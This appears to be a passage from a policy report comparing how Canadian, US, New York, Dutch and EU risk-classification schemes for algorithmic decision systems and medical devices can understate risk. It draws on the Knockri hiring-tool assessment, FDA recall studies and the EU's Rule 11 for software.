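|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least two experts | A person must make the final decision | Head of the department |
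| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must make the final decision | Treasury Board |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. From Level II upwards, the department must also give public notice that it uses the system, explain each refusal to the person concerned, and study how the system affects people of different genders, ages and other characteristics. Some duties, such as testing for bias and consulting lawyers, apply at every level.

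The scheme is more likely to miss cases because a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This lowers the rating of unclear cases, which often belong in the upper tier.

The other problem is that understating a system's risk can exempt it from peer review. Peer reviewers examine the impact assessment as well as the system (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025). But the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review only at Levels II to IV, so no reviewer has to check the answers that put a system at Level I.

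### A hiring tool one point from the boundary

In February 2024 the Treasury Board Secretariat, which writes the questionnaire and oversees compliance with it, published an assessment of Knockri, a hiring tool it planned to try out itself. Knockri transcribes candidates' recorded interview answers and scores them by how many of the desired behaviours they mention. The Secretariat expected to use it on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs.

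Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the assessed tool a raw score of 33. The questionnaire then had a maximum of 126 raw points and 46 mitigation points, according to an earlier version of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A score of 33 is 26.2% of the raw maximum, which would have put the assessed tool in Level II. But it also had 37 mitigation points, the minimum needed to reach 80% of the 46 available and qualify for the deduction. This lowered its score to 28, or 22%, which put it in Level I.

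At least two of those 37 points are open to question. The Secretariat claimed one for having "undertaken" a privacy impact assessment, but gave April 2024 as the estimated completion date, two months after it published the form. A department could reasonably read "undertaken" to include work in progress. The Secretariat claimed another for removing identifying details from personal information, but the method it described was deleting the information after five years, which is a different precaution. Losing either point would have moved the tool to Level II.

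A larger problem with the raw score is that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat answered "No" when asked whether the system would use personal information as input, although the input was recordings of people answering interview questions. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* describes Knockri as collecting and storing sensitive personal information. Another department's form, completed on the same version of the questionnaire, shows that "yes" adds four points and that using the information in a decision about the same people adds two more.

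| Answers | Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Share of maximum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 33 | 37 | 28 | 22% | I |
| No point for the unfinished privacy assessment | 33 | 36 | 33 | 26% | II |
| "Yes" to both personal information questions | 39 | 37 | 33 | 26% | II |
| Both changes | 39 | 36 | 39 | 31% | II |

Other answers depend more on judgement. The Secretariat expected "little to no impact" on people's economic interests, partly because the number of job openings stays the same whichever selection method it uses. That reasoning holds for applicants as a group, but a good candidate whom the tool scores badly may miss out on a salary. The Secretariat's answer added one point to the raw score, whereas connecting the tool to other IT systems added four. Of the 33 points, 16 came from questions about data and only 13 from the section on impact.

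Based on the published facts, Level II seems correct under the Secretariat's own rules. The harm could still have been small, because the Secretariat planned to have an adviser review every candidate, whatever the tool's score, and candidates could ask for an in-person assessment instead. The Secretariat chose to add the adviser's review, which neither Level I nor Level II requires.

The main requirement the tool avoided was a mandatory review by an outside expert. That expert could have examined the nine risks listed in the privacy assessment, which included inaccurate scores and bias against candidates with disabilities. In the impact assessment, however, the organisation that wanted to use the tool had answered that the tool would not create or worsen barriers for people with disabilities. In the privacy assessment, the same organisation concluded that safeguards should reduce the risks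 to a low or acceptable level.

### Two ratings for much the same model

In a second case near the boundary, Employment and Social Development Canada built a machine learning model to sort old employment insurance claims that might need recalculating. The model predicts whether a claimant's benefit rate would rise, fall or stay the same, so that staff can close claims where the rate would stay the same. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a one-time use of the model gave it 27 raw points and put it in Level II.

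The same official completed a newer version of the questionnaire for a closely related project, which covered the continuing flow of claims. This time Employment and Social Development Canada reported a raw score of 30 but placed the system in Level I. The levels depend on the percentage of available points, and the newer questionnaire had more of them, so a higher raw score led to a lower level. The project no longer needed peer review or public notice.

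A different answer to one question would also have changed this result. The official said on the older form that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points, but answered "no" on the newer one. If "yes" was still worth three points, it would have raised the score to 33 out of 126, which is Level II. The official may have been right both times, since the two projects were not identical and public interest in a backlog can fade. But officials aren't asked to explain that answer on either form.

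The case for a low rating is stronger here than for the hiring tool. In the older assessment, the department estimated that claimants the model wrongly passed over would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. Staff would check some closed claims at random, and anyone who asked about a claim would get a recalculation. Still, the questionnaire had no question about how many people the model would affect, and the department receives about 300,000 recalculation requests a year. If the model wrongly denied an increase on 1% of them, claimants would lose about $2.7 million a year, assuming the average loss of $900.

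The deduction does not always change a system's level. Public Services and Procurement Canada reported a raw score of 54 for another system, which the deduction lowered to 46. On the 126-point scale, those scores are 43% and 37%, both within Level II. The questionnaire is most vulnerable when a system is close to a boundary between levels, because the scoring is public and a department can usually see which answers would move the system across.

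Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added questions that address some of these gaps. Departments must now state what proportion of their clients the system will be applied to, and how badly it could affect someone it wrongly includes or overlooks. They must also describe what the impacts "may be" rather than what they "will likely be", which should bring in severe but improbable harms. The proportion of clients still does not show whether a system affects 100 people or a million.

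### What the Canadian record leaves out

The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* reported in 2021 that only two tools had been through the assessment and that an internal review described the rules as too narrow. Kaye (2024) found in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Kaye does not break the 22 down by level, so the count doesn't show whether low ratings are unusually common.

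The government's first public register of AI systems, released in November 2025, gives a much larger number. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counts 409 systems in it, across 42 departments and agencies. The directive may not require an assessment for all of them, because it covers only systems in production that make or support an administrative decision about a client. The register includes early projects, and 86% of its systems are for internal use. The fields that the paper lists for each entry include the developer, the users and the data sources, but not an impact level. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many of the 409 systems fall under the directive.

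At least one department, National Defence, did not complete the assessment, according to press findings recounted in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. Such an omission can do more damage than a low score, because outsiders can at least dispute a doubtful answer that a department has published. In 2023 the government expanded the directive to cover hiring and other internal services, and required publication before launch, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the directive may also extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions.

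The officials who run the scheme acknowledge that the quality of assessments varies. One of them, Benoit Deshaies, told Kaye that departments don't have to work with the central team, but that assessments tend to be better when they do. IT staff, who might know little about law or human rights, often wrote the early ones. Some low ratings may therefore be honest mistakes, which a second reader with legal training could correct without much work.

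Publication also lets people outside government do some of the checking. Immigration lawyers told Kaye that the forms were their main public source on the automated systems that sort their clients' applications. For one work permit system, the department also published its analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics. The lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants. They had tried to obtain such documents before, with little success.

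### High-impact labels in the US government

The US federal government uses a definition instead of a score. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, an AI use is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum includes a list of uses that are presumed high-impact, but an agency can determine that a use on the list does not meet the definition.

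The agency would have to decide whether the job applicant tool's ranking is "a principal basis" for rejecting someone or only one of several things a recruiter considers. The AI Act raises much the same question by exempting systems that do not materially influence a decision.

An agency can also keep the high-impact label but avoid some of the duties. Its chief AI officer may waive a safeguard in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary. A waiver is therefore easier to challenge than a decision not to apply the label, because the public learns that the agency considered the use high-impact.

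Agencies labelled 445 AI uses high-impact in 2025, or 12% of the inventory. In 2024 they labelled 227, or 13%, under an earlier definition based on effects on rights and safety. The similar shares do not show that the labels are accurate, because agencies could be making the same mistakes each year. FedScoop found that the share varies widely between agencies, but that does not show whether the labels are accurate either, since a prison service and a statistics office should have different shares.

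Any high-impact uses that agencies missed would be among the 3,166 without the label. An auditor could draw 200 of these at random and classify them without seeing the agency's answer. If 10 turned out to be high-impact, the best estimate for the whole group would be about 158, which would mean agencies had missed roughly a quarter of all high-impact uses. The inventory's totals don't show how many uses were missed. They also don't show how many of the 445 labeled systems have completed the required tests and impact assessments, because an agency applies the label before it finishes that work.

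### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to private employers, who have more to lose from a bad result than a government department does. Since July 2023, an employer can use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

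The employer first decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by concluding that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the interview, a claim that few people outside the company could check.

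In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing report. The employer may use no such tool, may use one that the law does not cover, or may be breaking the law, and outsiders cannot tell which.

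The innocent explanations may not fully account for the low number of reports. If each of the 18 reports came from a different employer, compliance was complete only if no more than about 5% of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 30% did, about 117 should have published a report, and only about 15% of those complied. Nobody has established the true percentage, and the city's narrow definition may have made it quite low. Employers also have a reason to conceal bad results, since a published audit showing bias could help a rejected candidate sue.

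The New York State Comptroller came closer to overturning particular judgements in an audit published in December 2025. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. They also found that the department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, and that three-quarters of their test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place.

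These violations are only potential, because proving one would require evidence of how recruiters actually use the scores. Even so, two public bodies looked at the same companies and reached very different totals, which suggests that the city's figure is a poor guide to compliance. The small number of complaints is also poor evidence, because a candidate who never receives a notice may not know that a tool scored the application.

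### Dutch systems that nobody had rated

In the Netherlands, the more basic problem was that many government AI systems had no risk estimate. For *Focus on AI in central government*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) asked 70 public organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half. Only about 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public algorithm register.

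These systems had no low rating for the auditors to overturn. Many may be harmless, and some were still experiments. The organisations supplied the list themselves, so it leaves out any software they did not recognise as AI. The survey came before the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, so the share without an assessment may have fallen since.

If an organisation can keep running an AI system until someone rates it, postponing the rating has the same effect as giving the system the lowest rating, and no official has to sign a false answer. A government could remove that advantage by treating every unrated system as high-risk after a fixed date. This would lead to some needless reviews, but an organisation with a harmless system could avoid one by completing the self-rating form.

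## Medical device classes

Medical devices offer evidence that most AI schemes lack, because regulators have sorted devices into risk classes for decades and manufacturers often recall devices that turn out to be dangerous. Researchers can therefore look up how closely anyone examined a dangerous product before it went on sale. The United States and the European Union also classify devices in very different ways. In the US, the regulator decides the class of each type of device, while in the EU the manufacturer classifies its own product using written rules.

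### How the FDA assigns a class

Until 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally did not review medical devices before they went on sale. Congress then created three classes of device. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of class I, powered wheelchairs of class II and implantable pacemakers of class III. A company that makes powered wheelchairs does not have to estimate how much harm they could do, because the FDA has already put that type of device in class II.

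Most class I devices need no review before sale. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to show, usually with a clinical trial, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Most class II devices take a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), 67% of devices entering the market were exempt from review, about a third went through 510(k), and 1% went through PMA.

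A device of a type that did not exist in 1976 and has no equivalent on the market starts in class III, whatever its risk. The FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that if the new device has low or moderate risk, its manufacturer can apply for a lower class through the De Novo procedure. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate.

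A high class does not guarantee a heavy review. The FDA let some class III device types from before 1976 use the lighter 510(k) route until it could settle their status, and it was still working through them in 2009. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that the FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices through 510(k) from 2003 to 2007. In the same years, it approved 78% of 217 original PMA applications, or about 169. So more than half of these class III clearances and approvals came through 510(k), although nobody had understated the devices' risk.

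### Clearance by similarity

The FDA may find a new device substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate, only if both have the same intended use. The new device must also either have the same technological characteristics as the predicate or come with information showing that it is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. Equivalence is easier to check than a forecast of harm because the reviewer can compare two existing products.

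However, comparing a device with its predicate shows that the device is safe only if the predicate was safe. The Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k), with some exceptions, is not meant to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and described it as "technically a classification mechanism" for getting a new device into class II. When advisory panels first sorted the devices already on sale in 1976, they considered the risks of each type and did not assess individual products. Manufacturers then used those products as predicates. Since 1990 the law has also let them use devices cleared through 510(k), so a new device can be the latest in a long chain of devices that nobody ever tested for safety.

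*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced such chains for the meshes that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two of the eleven dated from before 1976, and the FDA's website had no information about their safety. Six others were missing the legally required summary. In the summaries for the remaining three, manufacturers claimed some laboratory testing but gave no results and no clinical data. A manufacturer may have done tests even if the summary is missing, but outsiders cannot check the start of the chain.

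Small differences can also add up. Suppose the first symptom-checking app misses 5% of heart attacks, and reviewers accept each new app if its miss rate is at most one percentage point higher than its predicate's. After ten generations, an app could miss 15%, even though every comparison met the standard. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* calls this drift "predicate creep" and names it as one reason regulators cleared metal-on-metal hip implants, which later became a well-known failure.

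The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing 510(k) for class II devices with a new system, once the FDA had enough information to design one. It did not think unsafe devices had caused a public health crisis, and it accepted that years of clinical use give some confidence in old products. It also found that records of how devices performed after sale were too poor to show how safe the devices were. Its case against 510(k) therefore rested mostly on what the procedure tests and much less on evidence of harm.

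### How a manufacturer chooses a class in Europe

The EU has four classes of medical device: I, IIa, IIb and III. A manufacturer determines its device's class by applying the classification rules to its own description of what the device is for. For most class I devices, the manufacturer then compiles the documentation and itself declares that the device meets the law. For class IIa and above, it needs a notified body, an accredited company that carries out third-party assessments.

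*The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* (Kyhlstedt, 2022) describes what notified bodies do for each class of software. For class IIa, they audit the company's quality system before the product goes on sale and every year afterwards, with at least one unannounced visit every five years. They also review the technical documentation, including basic clinical data, for a sample of devices in each category. Class III is the only class in which they review every new product and examine its clinical performance more extensively.

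Notified bodies are commercial companies. Reporters for The BMJ and other outlets used a fake hip implant to show how a manufacturer could get a substandard product past them. The number of notified bodies fell from 75 to 58 over several years under the scrutiny that followed. The current EU regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sets stricter conditions for becoming a notified body.

That regulation also introduced Rule 11 for software. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* quotes the rule, which puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. The class depends on the manufacturer's intended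 use, not the technology, so a simple formula and a large neural network with the same purpose get the same class.

### One symptom checker in two systems

Suppose a company makes an app where a person types in their symptoms. The app asks follow-up questions, lists conditions that might explain the symptoms, and advises the person to rest, see a doctor or go to hospital.

In the US, the company first has to find out whether the FDA will review the app. Under its 2022 software policy, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against apps that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a doctor. If the app goes further, for example by using a trained model to diagnose heart attacks, the company needs a predicate. Without one, the app starts in class III, and the company would probably apply for De Novo. If the application succeeds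 and the app ends up in class II, competitors can use it as a predicate instead of proving safety from scratch.

In the EU before May 2021, the company could usually put the app in class I itself. British guidance still follows the older approach. *Appendix 1 symptom checkers* places these apps in class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", which moves them to IIa. An app that lists every matching condition in alphabetical order stays in class I, while one that gives a patient even an indicative diagnosis may move to IIa. The company could therefore get a lighter review by sorting the conditions alphabetically, which would make the app less useful without making it much safer.

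Rule 11 takes the app out of class I but leaves some doubt about which higher class it belongs in. Bad advice about chest pain could lead to a death, so by the wording of the rule the app might belong in class III. EU guidance reproduced in *The Italian landscape of digital therapeutics in a European context* also bases the class on how much the information matters to the decision. For a critical condition, the guidance puts software that diagnoses in class III, software that "drives" clinical management in IIb and software that only "informs" it in IIa. The company could defend describing the app in any of these three ways.

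| System | Who places the app | Likely class | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, simple symptom checklist | FDA, by policy | Requirements not enforced | None |
| US, first app of a new type | FDA | III by default, then probably II | FDA examines safety and effectiveness |
| US, later app of the same type | FDA | II | FDA examines similarity to the first |
| EU before May 2021, and UK | Manufacturer | I, unless it allows direct diagnosis | None in class I |
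| EU under Rule 11 | Manufacturer, checked by a notified body | IIa to III | Notified body |

The American company has less control over its class, but it can still choose its predicate and describe its intended use. The FDA has to accept the comparison with the predicate before the app goes on sale, whereas an EU authority may never look at a class I declaration.

### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health, a British company, sold an app much like this one and assigned it to class I itself, so patients could use its chatbot before any outside assessor had examined it. Thousands used it, including patients of an NHS practice that Babylon supported. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* reported that no peer-reviewed randomised trial showed how the software performed on real patients.

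Babylon did publish a validation study. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* criticises the study for describing its methods too briefly and having no authors independent of the company. The case study also reports that the validation study's claims helped justify a trial in NHS 111, a telephone advice service. Before that trial, the NHS ran its own test of the software on past "serious incidents" in the area, and the software gave appropriate advice in every case. The NHS apparently published no further details. If there were 30 incidents, a perfect result would show with 95% confidence only that the software failed in less than about 10% of such cases.

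David Watkins, a cancer consultant, spent several years posting videos of what he considered dangerous advice from Babylon's chatbot. Some of the alleged errors concerned heart attacks, according to *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021). After a meeting with Watkins in October 2020, two senior figures at the UK's device regulator wrote to him setting out their own concerns. Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’* reported that the regulator was still exploring how to address them. The letter shows that the regulator had doubts about a widely used product that its own rules had not required anyone to check, but it does not establish how often the chatbot was wrong or whether it injured anyone.

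A higher class might not have helped as much as Babylon's critics hoped. In class IIa, a notified body would have audited how Babylon developed its software and might have sampled its documents, including the validation study. According to Kyhlstedt, only class III devices get the more extensive clinical review. A class IIa assessor could have asked for a better study but would not have been required to test the chatbot on heart attack cases.

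Babylon's choice of class was common. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* tested several such tools on heart attack cases and found that most were in class I and certified only by their makers. All had disclaimers that they were not designed to give medical diagnosis or advice, which is at odds with the purpose of a symptom checker. Babylon collapsed in 2023, and eMed took over its UK business. eMed offers a class I triage tool that, according to its instructions, is not for life-threatening emergencies such as severe chest pain. That exclusion is sensible, but people often use a symptom checker because they don't know whether they are having an emergency.

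### What recall counts can show

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) makes the best-known argument that the FDA classifies devices too low. It examines the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA judged could cause serious health problems or death. Of these devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k), 8 (7%) had been exempt from review, and only 21 (19%) had gone through PMA. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the system needed reform because most of the dangerous devices had received light review or none.

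These figures count missed cases but don't account for the number of devices on each route. Dividing each route's serious recalls by its share of devices entering the market, as given by the Institute of Medicine, yields 21 recalls per percentage point for PMA devices, compared with about 2.4 for 510(k) devices and 0.1 for exempt ones. The comparison is rough because the shares and the recalls cover different periods. Even so, the classes seem to have ranked devices correctly by risk, although the raw counts made the ranking look almost backwards.

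Thirteen of the 80 devices cleared through 510(k) were in class III. The FDA had rated them as high-risk but still let them take the lighter route, so a higher rating would not have changed their review. Therefore, at most 75 of the 113 devices (66%) could have been in too low a class.

Dubin and colleagues did the calculation properly. They followed every device that the FDA cleared through 510(k) or approved through an original PMA application from 2008 to 2017, and recorded recalls until the end of 2019. (The FDA also numbers recalls by class, but there class I is the most serious, so the table avoids the term.)

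| Route | Devices | Devices with any recall | Devices with a recall of the most serious kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 28,246 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 216 (0.8%) |
| PMA | 310 | 84 (27.1%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Of the 232 devices with the most serious kind of recall, 93% had come through 510(k). But after allowing for time on the market, a PMA device was 7.3 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have such a recall. Someone who quotes only the first figure could easily persuade a legislature that light review is the main problem.

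The second figure also has a weakness, because the FDA counts modified products differently under the two routes. A manufacturer that significantly changes a 510(k) device needs a new clearance, which counts as another device. A manufacturer that changes a PMA device files a supplement, and the FDA still counts one device. Dubin and colleagues cite estimates of the median number of supplements per device that range from 6.5 to 50. An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years, probably by including supplements, and found that only 0.45% had a serious recall. By that count, PMA devices were safer than 510(k) devices. Comparisons of recall rates for AI models will have the same problem, because the rates depend on whether each new version counts as a separate model.

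Even if recall rates were measured perfectly, a device could have few recalls because it is harmless, because strict review removed its faults, or because nobody noticed the harm. PMA devices are more dangerous to begin with, and regulators watch them more closely after approval. To show that a class was too low, a researcher would have to estimate how many recalls stricter review would have prevented and what that review would have cost.

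In Dubin and colleagues' breakdown by medical specialty, 41 of the 1,196 anaesthesia devices cleared through 510(k) had a recall of the most serious kind (3.4%), not far below the 5.2% for PMA devices. Only six of the 5,375 orthopaedic devices did (0.1%). If PMA review would have prevented half of these recalls, the FDA would have had to do about 58 extra reviews for each serious recall avoided in anaesthesia, and about 1,800 in orthopaedics. A few faulty product lines could explain part of the difference, and implants may take years to fail, so these figures justify examining anaesthesia devices but not yet moving them to PMA.

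Heavier review may also prevent fewer failures than expected. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes an analysis by Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved through its premarket approval pathway between 2014 and 2023. They found that most features of the devices and of the studies behind their approval had no significant link with later recalls. With only 193 devices, they could have missed a modest effect. But if clinical trials do little to help the regulator predict which devices will fail, raising a device's class mainly delays its sale, unless the higher class also brings closer monitoring afterward.

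### Devices based on recalled predecessors

A manufacturer may legally cite a predicate that has had the most serious kind of recall. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a recall of this kind from 2017 to 2021. The researchers could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of these (44%) had used a predicate that also had a recall of this kind.

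The 44% alone has the same flaw as Zuckerman's 71%, because it comes only from devices that failed. If 44% of all devices had recalled predicates, the figure would show no link between recalled predicates and failure. The researchers therefore also compared new devices based on recalled predicates with devices based on similar predicates that had no such recall. Those with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

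This is strong evidence that a predicate's recall is a useful warning, but it does not prove that the new device inherited the same fault. Some kinds of device, such as pumps that deliver drugs into a vein, are hard to make safe, so the predicate and the new device may fail for unrelated reasons. A manufacturer with poor quality control may also cite its own earlier product as the predicate. Matching reduces these differences but does not remove them all. Whether or not the fault was inherited, a regulator could use the warning, for example by sending any device with a recalled predicate to a fuller review.

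A second study from 2023 found a smaller effect, though it counted more than the most serious recalls. MedTech Dive reports that applicants citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to have a recall themselves. The same study found fewer recalls among products based on older predicates, which seems to conflict with the worry about chains that go back to 1976. The likely reason is that if a device is still in use after 30 years, its faults have had time to appear, so a recent predicate with undiscovered faults may be more dangerous.

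### Recalls of AI devices

Clearance of AI devices in the US depends heavily on such comparisons. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared are for radiology, and that 510(k) is the main route. A company can therefore get clearance for software that finds tumours in scans by comparing it with earlier software that does much the same, even if nobody has shown that either one helps patients live longer.

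*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues put this early recall rate at about twice that of all 510(k) devices and suggest that the process may overlook early failures of AI.

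About 8% of the AI devices had a recall within five years, which is not alarming given that 12.6% of all 510(k) devices in Dubin and colleagues' study had one within nine. The finding about early recalls is weaker than it looks, partly because many AI devices were new when the study ended. A device that has been on sale for 18 months cannot have had a recall in its third year, so the recalls of any young group of products will look early. The two studies also counted recalls differently, and some AI devices had many recalls, so a few products could account for a large part of the 43%.

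Lee and colleagues' result on testing is more useful. Devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for clearance period, specialty and type of manufacturer. Unmeasured differences between companies could still explain some of this. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with recall risk. A regulator could check the application for such data and review the device more closely if they are missing, without having to predict its impact.

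Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also have more users to notice faults and more staff to report them. A small company's faulty product might never appear in recall records, so a regulator that relied on recalls to set device classes could reward companies for not looking for faults.

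### What the FDA no longer reviews

The FDA can also change the review burden by deciding what counts as a device or which devices it will exempt from enforcement. A 2016 law excludes from the definition of a device some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on such software and on wellness products. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that the agency will not enforce device requirements for certain prediction software. The FDA also withdrew guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically.

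The FDA's new policy on wellness products covers some wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin. The agency will not focus its oversight on them if they meet certain criteria, according to the National Law Review. A watch that shows normal blood pressure seems harmless when a jogger checks it out of curiosity. The same reading could do serious harm if it led someone with high blood pressure to stop taking medicine, even though the company's description of the watch would be the same.

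Lawyers disagree about how much is new in the FDA's two documents. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* describes them as making existing law and policy more transparent. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI.

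The change probably prevents many needless reviews, since most wellness products do little harm. Any harm it causes will be hard to measure, because manufacturers have less reason to report faults in products outside the FDA's oversight, and products the FDA does not treat as devices may never appear in its recall database. If the agency has excluded products that need review, it would be difficult to repeat for them the studies that revealed weaknesses in 510(k).

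The symptom app may fall outside the law's definition of a device if the company sells it to doctors, who can check the reasoning behind each suggestion. That exclusion does not apply if the company sells the same software to patients.

### Rule 11 and the shortage of assessors

With Rule 11, the EU tried to correct a classification that had become too low for much modern software. The earlier directive dated from 1993, long before smartphone apps. Kyhlstedt cites a review that found poor and variable accuracy in apps that judge whether a mole might be cancerous. In Kyhlstedt's analysis, the directive already required such apps to be safe and to have suitable clinical evidence, but its weakness was that nobody outside the company checked a class I app.

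The Dutch public health institute estimated the effect of the new rules on 56 types of medical software. Of the 33 types in class I, 24 (73%) would move to a higher class. Two of the 16 types in class IIa would also move up. These figures count types of software, so they don't show what share of the apps people use had to move.

The change created more work for notified bodies just as stricter conditions reduced their number. In February 2020 only 11 had approval under the new regulation, compared with 58 under the old directive. If those 11 had taken over all the existing work, their average workload would have grown more than fivefold, before counting the additional software. More bodies gained approval later, but A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* reports that the EU extended the transition several times because notified bodies still lacked capacity. Manufacturers told the Commission that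 they had delayed or cancelled products.

During the transition, a company could keep selling an app without a notified body's certificate if it had declared the app to be in class I before 26 May 2021. Kyhlstedt gives May 2025 as the end of this period, but the EU has since extended it to the end of 2028 for most software. DocMCP's *MDCG 2021-25 rev.1* lists the conditions, which include applying to a notified body by May 2024 and making no significant change to the app's design or purpose. Software that Rule 11 moved to a higher class in 2021 could therefore go more than seven years without the assessment that class requires.

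Companies had a clear reason to finish their declarations before the deadline, much as makers of hiring tools now have a reason to launch before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. The number that did so for that reason is unknown. A company that declared its app in April 2021 might have rushed to avoid an assessment, or it might have finished the app then anyway. A monthly count of declarations would help, because a surge before the deadline and a slump after it would be hard to explain any other way. The studies of Rule 11 described here do not include such a count.

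The ban on significant changes can discourage companies from improving their AI. A company that retrains its model to catch more heart attacks risks losing the old status, which it could keep by leaving a mediocre model alone or by calling a large update minor. The rule protects patients from untested changes, but in this case the existing version has not had an outside assessment either.

### The 2025 proposal

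In December 2025 the Commission proposed revisions to the device regulation that would put some products in lower classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) lists software among them and notes that devices moved down to class I would no longer need a notified body. Under the proposed Rule 11, software would be in class I by default, with higher classes for software whose output matters more to treatment and whose patients have more serious conditions.

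Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, doubt that much software would move to a lower class. As they read the text, class IIa would already include software that only informs decisions in serious or critical situations, as well as software used in non-serious situations. Almost no software would then fall into class I by default. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reaches a similar conclusion. The symptom app would probably stay in IIa or above.

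Freyer and colleagues are more worried that the uncertainty would move to the edge of class I. The difference between "informing" and "driving" a medical decision would now matter there, and a device wrongly placed in class I would get no outside assessment. The proposal lets a manufacturer or notified body ask an authority to settle a dispute over the class. But a manufacturer that confidently puts its app in class I has no notified body to disagree with it, so the cases that most need a second opinion may never reach the authority.

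Under the AI Act's product route, an AI device is high-risk only if device law requires a notified body to assess it. A company that gets its app into class I would therefore avoid both the duties of a higher device class and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It would gain more by understating the app's risk, but might be no more likely to be caught.

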